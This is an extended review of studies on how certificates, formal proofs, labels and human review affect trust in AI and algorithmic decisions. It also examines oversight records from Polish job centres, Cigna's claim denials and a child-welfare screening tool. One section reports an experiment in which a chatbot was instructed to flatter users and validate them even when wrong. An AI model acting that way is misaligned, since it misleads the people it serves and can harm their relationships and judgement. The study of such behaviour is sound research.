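Each participant dealt with one of four advisors. Three were versions of FinBot, a robo-advisor (an AI system that invests people's money). Some participants read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. Others read that a mathematical proof showed it worked correctly, and a third group read nothing about its quality. The fourth advisor was a human, Holger Müller, whose training and work met the standards of the chamber of commerce.

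### What the proof guaranteed

Ordinary testing tries a system on a limited number of cases, so it can miss faults in cases that nobody tried. Formal verification translates the system and the desired property into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the formula holds for every possible input. If it doesn't, the solver returns a counterexample, an input on which the system fails.

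Tausch and colleagues give an example of what such a proof could establish for a robo-advisor:

∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

Here x stands for a customer's answers and f(x) for the portfolio the system recommends. Cautious customers get a low-risk portfolio whatever their other answers are, while customers who like risk may get a riskier one. The guarantee doesn't cover customers who are neither cautious nor keen on risk, and it doesn't cover whether anyone makes a profit.

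Participants also read about the limits of each check. Those with the certified FinBot read that it met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. Those with the proven FinBot read that it would reliably deliver the results it was supposed to, but that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. The proof was therefore stronger evidence about FinBot's results, though not about everything a customer might care about.

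### How people responded to the proof

| | No information | Certificate | Proof | Certified human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1–7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the advisor (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

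The three versions of FinBot got almost the same ratings for trust and dependability, and the version with no information had the highest trust rating by a small margin. The only clear difference was that participants felt they understood the proven FinBot better than the version with no information. This is a little odd, because they could learn almost nothing from the proof about how FinBot chose investments.

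The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than with either alternative. Tausch and colleagues suggest that assurances might influence behavior without people noticing. But the averages differed much less, and the differences were not statistically significant in either of the study's two tests. People also favored round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so the median can jump when a few people switch between them. The FinBot with the proof also had the largest share of participants who invested nothing (7.5%).

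Half the participants then read that their investments had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that they had lost 3% a year, which would turn €50,000 into about €80,500 or €42,900. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, a very large effect. The researchers had expected certificates and proofs to make a loss more disappointing, but found no clear sign of this.

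Tausch and colleagues think people relied too heavily on the outcome, since luck affects investments and a proof is better evidence of quality. This seems only partly right. The outcome was some evidence about the advisor's strategy, because participants read that both the strategy and the market had contributed to it. Investors also mainly want a good return for the risk they take, and neither the certificate nor the proof addressed that.

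The portfolio may also have made the proof less convincing. Everyone saw the same description of a portfolio that mixed government bonds with shares and cryptocurrencies. A cautious participant who had just read that FinBot provably did what it should might have doubted that claim when they saw the cryptocurrencies.

When people use a system themselves, their experience also seems to affect their trust more than a certificate does. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, describes a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before using it, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant about it. Afterward, their trust depended mostly on how reliable the system had been. Unlike in the investment study, an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate.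 But the certificate also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when the advice was correct.

### Labels that raised trust

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals generally did not affect participants' trust in AI systems, although trust rose among those who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, even though they understood these the least. The British focus groups, by contrast, had found the term "formal verification" hardly reassuring. Perhaps people want a guarantee that a system works but don't recognize the technical name for one.

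*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found more favorable results in 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. They eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about performance.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, borrowed scenarios from that survey for three experiments. In the first two, with 128 and 232 people, participants imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob, which decided whom to invite for an interview. The third had 846 participants, nearly all in the United Kingdom, and added low-stakes systems that recommended music and television series.

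In the third experiment, a label raised people's belief in the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04, or from mildly unwilling to neutral. The label had about the same effect for job applications as for music.

The two smaller experiments found larger effects, but they recruited through social media and their results were inconsistent. The same simple label on the same system raised belief in its competence by 0.95 points in the first experiment and 2.06 in the second. The third experiment therefore gives a better estimate of the effect's size.

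The label also lowered the competence rating of an unlabeled system. Participants who rated one system with a label and one without gave the unlabeled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from participants who saw no labels. A company could therefore lose trust because a competitor gets a label, even if both systems work equally well.

### Why the results conflict

Small samples can't explain the whole conflict. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label raised belief in competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The averages and spreads reported by Tausch and colleagues imply that the proof's effect on trust, compared with no information, was between a loss of 0.34 points and a gain of 0.10 (95% confidence interval), and that gain is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The interval for the certificate is similar. The two studies measured trust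 with different questions, but an effect as large as the label's in the British study should have shown up in the German one.

The stakes don't explain it either. De Almeida and colleagues found that stakes made no difference, although Scharowski et al.'s work suggests that labels should help most in high-stakes cases, such as an inheritance of €100,000.

Another explanation is that labels help only systems that people don't already trust enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this "tipping point" theory in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. But without a label, FinBot and the British study's systems both scored close to the middle of their scales, so the theory would predict similar effects in the two studies.

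The British study told participants that some AI systems had received a label and that this one had not, which made the missing label unusually obvious. The comparison group for FinBot read nothing about its quality. Pointing out the missing label probably increased the label's effect, but it can't fully explain that effect, because the two smaller experiments apparently just left out the label and found larger effects.

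The wording seems more important. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that an expert panel had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, without mentioning anything the label didn't cover. The descriptions of FinBot's certificate and proof each included a warning about what they did not ensure. If the warnings canceled out the reassurance, a certifier who states a certificate's limits may make it much less persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing the same certificate with and without the warning.

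The word "trustworthy" probably matters less. In Dorsch and Deroy (2024), *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, 478 people read about driving assistance that experts would call either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The wording did not affect how much participants blamed the AI system when something went wrong, how confident they would be using it, or their overall acceptance of it. The "trustworthy" group did rate the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. But these were two of thirteen tests, and if the wording made no difference and the tests were independent, at least two would come out significant about 14% of the time. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the study can't show whether both raised trust.

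The type of task may also have contributed. A job applicant has to send MyJob a CV and personal data, and Scharowski et al. found that labels ease worries about data more than other worries. FinBot's customers had more reason to worry about performance.

### Who does the checking

A survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a political science conference in 2026, found that companies benefit from having their AI systems audited, but that people value internal audits less than external ones. This fits the polls in which Americans preferred independent experts to companies as testers. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, however, outside audits did little or no better than notice alone.

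People also seem to care who writes the standards. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of AI companies. Each description combined five traits, and the analysis used 16,200 grades. The table shows how much each trait raised the grade.

| The company... | Compared with a company that... | Gain |
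|---|---|---|
| fully explains how its AI works | explains nothing | 1.82 |
| considers the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | does neither | 1.52 |
| follows international industry standards | follows its own standards | 0.62 |
| follows national industry standards | follows its own standards | 0.47 |
| trains its AI on a large amount of public data | uses a small amount of public data | 0.43 |
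| makes AI that can handle many complex environments | makes AI that can handle only standard ones | 0.14 |

National standards produced three-quarters of the gain that international ones did, so most of the gain came from having outsiders write the standards at all. Participants did not learn whether anyone checked that the company followed the standards. The company's explanations had the largest effect in the study, although participants did not learn whether those explanations were accurate or understandable.

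The small effect of performance is harder to interpret. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assumed any of the systems would be good enough for their ordinary needs. The system descriptions in that study also gave no error rates. Waldman and Martin's respondents did read error rates and reacted strongly to them. People may overlook performance mainly when a description leaves it vague.

TÜV is well known in Germany, but its certificate had no measurable effect for FinBot, while an unnamed foundation's label worked in the British study. Seals helped among people who trusted the issuer, but this may be because people who readily trust institutions also readily trust AI systems. The 16 industry practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed cared about the credibility of whoever issued a label, and one called a label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". They had mixed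 views on whether companies could certify themselves.

### Whether people miss how strong a check is

People notice differences in quality when a label makes them easy to see. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some pictures included a traffic-light label that indicated in red, yellow or green how well the product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance and the price people would pay rose with the rating on the label, while advertising slogans had no effect on trust.

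Participants did not know what a product had to do to earn a green light, and there were no requirements, because Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random. The colors showed how well a product had supposedly done, but not how carefully anyone had checked it. Unlabeled products got about the same ratings as those with a yellow light, so if labels were voluntary, a company whose product earned a red light would do better to leave the label off.

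The British study has a similar limitation. In its second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised belief in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than a simple label did. People could tell from the list which topics the certifier had considered, but not whether the certifier had tested the system or just read the company's paperwork.

The claim that people miss the strength of a check therefore rests mainly on comparing FinBot's certificate with its proof. The difference in trust was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 points in favor of the certificate to 0.20 in favor of the proof. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on trust, at least with these descriptions.

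The result for investment is much weaker. Participants invested about €1,600 more on average with the proof than with the certificate, but the amounts varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from €6,000 in favor of the certificate to €9,000 in favor of the proof. A study would need about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a €5,000 difference. This one had about 130 per group, and the money was imaginary.

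The design also made the strength of a check harder to notice. Each participant saw only one version of FinBot, so those who read about the proof would recognize its strength only if they already knew that a proof is stronger evidence than a certificate. People who compare audits in a conjoint experiment can easily see that one company audits itself. People might also respond to the strength of a check if they saw a proof beside a certificate, with a sentence explaining what each rules out. When interviewers asked directly, 15 experts and 15 lay users agreed that high-risk systems need real-world testing and frequent checks, according to another summary by OwnYourAI.

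Tausch and colleagues planned a follow-up with a fuller explanation of formal verification and incentives that give people something to lose. They also suggested testing professionals, such as those who buy robo-advisors for banks, who may be better able to judge the value of a proof. Until someone runs such tests, a company that wants to reassure ordinary customers has little evidence that paying for a proof would work better than a certificate.

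## Experiments that measure both acceptance and effectiveness

Most of the systems in the experiments so far existed only as descriptions, so their safeguards had no errors to catch. When participants do a real task with right and wrong answers, researchers can measure whether a safeguard makes people more willing to use an algorithm and whether it improves the results.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly science and engineering students, to predict the percentile ranks of American high school students on a national math test. Each prediction was based on a profile of nine facts about the student, such as their favorite subject and how many of their friends were not going to college. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for a close prediction.

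Before each set of five students, participants chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the two estimates for any student differed by at most two percentiles. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could change them freely first. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the freedom to adjust had no effect.

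| | No adjustment | Adjustment allowed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Confidence in the predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 | 0.008 |
| Average error in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 | 0.04 |

Participants who could adjust the algorithm's estimates chose the algorithm more often and felt more confident, but their predictions were slightly worse, with about 3% more error. This loss of accuracy is the least certain of the three results. The difference in uptake is also harder to interpret because participants who could adjust the estimates knew they would get the source they chose only 60% of the time, so their choice mattered less.

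These participants changed 63% of the estimates, typically by about 11 percentiles, so they were not simply approving them. But they changed the worst estimates less often and by smaller amounts. When an estimate was off by at least 26 percentiles, they adjusted it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors (p = 0.02), and their adjustments averaged 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3 (p < 0.001).

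The participants had only the nine facts that the model used, so this result may not reflect carelessness. Both the participants and the model would probably underestimate a student who looked weak on paper but did brilliantly. The result therefore shows that reviewers with no extra information can't act as a safeguard against a model's extreme errors, but it is weaker evidence about whether people overlook errors they have the means to detect.

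### How much control people need

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had developed the same task to study why people avoid algorithms they know make mistakes. Their participants chose between a model's forecasts and their own unaided ones. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half the forecasts. Both groups with some control also made more accurate forecasts than the group with none, because more of them used the model.

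A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much control they had over the model's forecasts. Of those who could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When people could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even perfect use of the two-percentile adjustment could only have reduced the average error to 15.5. People knew the limit on their adjustments, but its size had no detectable effect on whether they chose the model.

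This seems to show that token control is enough to win acceptance, but people weren't necessarily mistaken to accept it, because having less control didn't make their forecasts worse. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who could adjust the model freely were less accurate than those who had to use it unchanged (p = 0.021). Those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles were about as accurate as the model (p = 0.531), and as satisfied as those who could adjust it freely.

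In a second round, participants chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used it unchanged and 24.5 for those who ignored it. Although participants selected their own groups, these differences may explain why control improved results here and not in Switzerland. Forecasts made without the model were much worse, so getting people to use it improved results even if their adjustments made its forecasts somewhat less accurate. In the Swiss experiment, Sele and Chugunova offered an alternative that was as good as the algorithm, so higher uptake could not improve results.

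### Warnings that change opinions more than decisions

A warning label should make people trust an AI system less and help them resist its bad advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels do both when the AI is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified.

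Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither reliably changed how much people thought they had been in the right, or their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict.

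Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a "false sense of protection". A lawmaker who tested the warning by asking users how much they trusted the chatbot would consider it a success. However, the warnings' effects on opinions and influence differ less than the title suggests. The two stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. The true effects on that belief could plausibly be as large as 0.19 or 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The evidence of failure is firmer for repairing the conflict, where the strongest warning probably helped by no more than 0.09.

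One possible reason for the weak protection is that none of the labels made people feel less understood or validated by the chatbot. If those feelings are what persuades people, a warning that the chatbot is biased may do little to protect them.

### Reviewers who see wrong advice

Reviewers of AI systems have to reject bad advice on other people's behalf. One obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of drug prescribing in which wrong advice from software increased prescribing errors by 56.9%. The evidence from legal decisions is less consistent. In one experiment the paper cites, few people who saw a computer's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend changed their own. In another, people followed an algorithm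 more when it rated Black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk.

AI systems in the public sector usually show their assessment first and then ask an official to confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues suspected that this timing matters. They had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last case. About half gave their own verdict before seeing the system's assessment, and 66.2% of them got the last case right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

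The advantage didn't last. When those who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their own, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 participants agreed with the system. Most of the others who got the case wrong at this step chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so the advice seems to have made people doubt a correct verdict more often than it made them adopt the wrong one.

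A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases whose evidence was clearer, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the system to guilt, people who judged before seeing the system's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, while those who saw it first put it at 28. Again, the groups were about equally accurate once both had seen the wrong advice. Asking reviewers to judge first isn't enough if they can revise their verdict afterward. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI system should give the second opinion and that another person or a committee should settle disagreements.

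These participants were laypeople. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

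Some professionals decided alone, while others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favored women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. So human oversight did not stop the AI system's discrimination, even though the overseers knew about the risk.

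Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals relied little on either system, picking the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, but even this weak influence reversed the direction of gender discrimination. The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic system, which predicted performance better than the fair one, and following either would have earned most of them more money. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

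In both studies, people often departed from the AI system's advice, but the advice still affected their decisions. How often reviewers overrule a system is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect people from it.

### When review improves results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

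A safeguard's effectiveness should be measured against the AI system working alone. When AI was better at the task than people, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI system's alone. When people were better, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. Two tasks from the same research team illustrate this difference, using an AI system that was equally accurate at both.

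| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding a person to the AI system would make fake-review detection slightly worse and bird identification much better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

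AI systems have improved a lot since 2023, so people probably judge better than AI in fewer tasks now than they did in these experiments. Human review can still be useful even when it lowers average accuracy. A doctor who slightly reduces the share of correct plans may be worth having if they catch the rare plan that would kill someone.

The reviewer can also know something the system doesn't. DocBot might recommend a drug because nobody recorded the patient's allergy, and a doctor who knows about it can correct the plan without being better than DocBot overall. Dietvorst and colleagues mention research in which forecasters with important information that an algorithm lacked sometimes improved its forecasts by making large adjustments. The tight limits that worked well in their own experiments could prevent such corrections.

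Irlenbusch's survey of experimental economics in *Human Trust in AI* (2026) concludes that overseers correct errors only if they have further relevant information, a reason to use it and the authority to challenge the system. One study found that people improved loan evaluations when they corrected bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information. In another, on screening teachers in Ghana, full automation did better than evaluators with AI assistance, because they ignored the recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

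Reviewers may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people had explanations of the AI system's advice but no such feedback, people and the AI system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did an estimated 0.30 better, although the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

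None of these studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the difference could have another cause. If feedback does help, the effect of review will depend on the job. A radiologist can often learn later whether a patient had a bleed, but a judge who keeps someone in jail before trial can't learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

Other faults are hard for even a skilled reviewer to see one case at a time. A recruiter comparing two applicants may have a good reason to prefer the man, and a pattern of favoring men only appears across hundreds of choices. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Most of the experiments described here tested only the correction of single outputs.

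### Adjusting one's own predictions and judging someone else's review

The experiments on adjustable forecasts come closest to measuring acceptance and effectiveness together, but their participants were in a different position from the public because they controlled the estimates themselves. At BetterTogether, for example, the doctor can change the plan but patients cannot.

People seem to value control for its own sake. Irlenbusch describes experiments in which people were reluctant to hand over decisions even when another person or an AI system was demonstrably better at making them. In a further study by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people make small changes raised their use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and their use of an algorithm's by a similar amount, from 46% to 69%. The public might respond less strongly to review by someone else, because it can't satisfy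 a wish to be in charge. Or they might respond more strongly, because patients expect a doctor to know more than a student forecasting test scores.

Participants in these experiments also chose whether to use an algorithm, with a few francs or dollars at stake. When a computer refuses someone's benefits claim, that person usually had no such choice, and may care about fairness or having a person to complain to. Irlenbusch cites a study in which people thought a human decision-maker was being kind by overriding an algorithm's score of them. A claimant could see an override as kind even if it made the decision less accurate.

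The Swiss participants were also asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They answered 75 on average, and over 30% chose 100. They had not learned how accurate their predictions were, so those who had adjusted the estimates didn't know that adjustment had made the results slightly less accurate. Sele and Chugunova point out that participants may have been unaware of this loss of accuracy or willing to accept it. Asking them again after telling them how much the adjustments had reduced accuracy would help to distinguish these explanations.

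## Records of human review and audits in deployed systems

Researchers can check laboratory tasks against right answers, but they mostly can't do this for the decisions of deployed systems. Governments and companies do keep other records, such as how often staff change a system's result, how long staff spend on each case, and whether an employer published an audit.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. Green concludes that the policies legitimize flawed tools. An agency can justify adopting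 a controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

The second claim, that an oversight requirement helped get a flawed tool adopted, is harder to test because we would need to know whether the agency would have adopted the tool without the requirement. Administrative records seldom show that. These records are better evidence of whether reviewers do their job.

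### Job counselors in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that the software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing files, and a counselor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from all regular programs. They could not appeal, so their main protection was the counselor, who could change the profile.

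Counselors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. They evidently knew they could, since 49.3% had done it at least once. The average counselor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so this rate amounts to one or two changed profiles per caseload.

Accepting the software's result took no effort, but changing it meant typing a justification. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check those records. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a similar problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where operators may not dare to override a system in case it later turns out to have been right.

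Counselors also had little time to find reasons to disagree. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counselor answered. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

Even so, the 0.58% understates counselors' influence, because they could get the profile they wanted by ticking different answers, which left no override in the records. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counselors might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile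 to what the unemployed person wanted.

The low rate is also not evidence that the profiles were accurate. The ministry had tuned the formula to produce groups of planned sizes, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work, so counselors who deferred to the software were following a budget decision that looked like an assessment.

Earlier research had attributed poor oversight mostly to reviewers' cognitive limits. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, adds policy, organization, professionalism and technology as influences. These matter when fixing such a system, because a course on automation bias would not have reduced the counselors' caseloads or changed the green warning.

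Some of the unemployed people whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know that anyone had profiled them. If they put up with the result, it can't have been because they trusted the counselor to correct it.

### Insurance doctors at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records that indicate how doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, did this. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers it acceptable. Doctors then sign off on denials in batches. PxDx is a simple matching rule and much older than today's AI systems, but the human reviewer has the same role in both.

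Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also said the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews the claims. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have sued the company in California for failing to review claims properly.

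Cigna's system saved money only if doctors hardly looked at the claims they denied. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the system's list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. But former executives said that a denial handled the usual way, by a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process.

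Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the time records are strong evidence that most of these claims got no real medical review. They don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and a simple rule could be right most of the time.

Appeals provide some evidence about errors. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer outside Cigna overturned the decision seven months after the test.

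Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In a letter to the company, US Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures on a different kind of Cigna denial, refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80% of those are overturned on appeal, according to ProPublica. If both rates applied to the 300,000 PxDx denials, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 of them, or 4%, and nobody would have taken a second look at the 285,000 that weren't appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of the unappealed denials were wrong too.

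### Child welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a US child welfare agency where human reviewers did better. Call workers there decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the agency should investigate, with the help of a tool that displays a risk score. For a time, a fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs and display some wrong scores. The researchers calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

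The workers were more likely to override the tool when the score was badly wrong. They were more likely to investigate a case that the fault had made look safer than it was than a case that had correctly received the same low score. The tool also marked some high-risk cases as mandatory to investigate, and workers were more likely to reject this instruction when the correct score would not have triggered it.

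They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest-risk group, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases where the same scores were correct. So their review probably did more to keep the agency from missing children at risk than to spare families needless investigations. Perhaps they thought missing a child was the worse mistake, or that nobody would blame them for being cautious.

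These workers had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that they could look up a family's correct history in the agency's own data. This fits the laboratory finding that reviewers help most when they have information the system lacks. Polish counselors also met the people they were assessing, but they had about five minutes with each and had to justify any disagreement in writing. According to former employees, PxDx doctors did not see patient records.

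The study is an exception to Green's first claim, at least if the claim means that people can never oversee algorithms well. However, the study counts a score as correct if the tool would have produced it without the fault. A working tool can still give a family the wrong score, and this comparison can't show whether the workers noticed when it did.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping, although critics often treat it as proof. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes police in Durham, England, who used a tool called HART to assess whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but careful officers would also have agreed frequently with a tool that was usually correct.

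The override rate mixes together two kinds of change:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that reviewers change) + (share that are right × share of those that reviewers change)

Three hypothetical offices each process 10,000 cases and change the output in 60 of them, a rate of 0.6%, close to Poland's. In this simplified example, changing a wrong output always makes it right.

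| | Wrong outputs from the system | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate system, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 60 | 0 | 1,940 |
| Inaccurate system, harmful reviewers | 2,000 | 0 | 60 | 2,060 |

All three offices could publish the same override rate, even though the first has the best review possible and the other two have almost none. A high rate is just as hard to interpret, because reviewers may be replacing good outputs with bad ones. An agency that responded to criticism by telling staff to override more often could easily make its decisions worse.

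To distinguish these cases, someone has to find out which outputs were right, including the ones that reviewers left alone. The most direct way is to draw a random sample of cases and have independent experts decide them from the full file, without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. Comparing the results would show how often reviewers change wrong outputs and how often they change right ones. Good reviewers do the first often and the second rarely. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make a similar comparison only because the fault happened to leave them with both the wrong and the correct scores. An agency could also plant errors in the outputs.

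At Cigna, outside doctors could examine a few hundred denials that nobody had appealed. A sample would be harder to judge in Poland, because the profiles had no clear right answer. Researchers could not just check who later found work, since the profile itself affected who got help. They could instead ask experienced counselors to interview a sample of people for an hour each and recommend what help they needed. If the counselors often disagreed, that would be reason to doubt whether anyone should sort people into three groups at all.

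Records of how long reviewers spend on each claim are easier to collect, but they are conclusive only when the time is very short. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have reviewed it carefully, but one who spends ten minutes might have used the time to find reasons for agreeing with the system.

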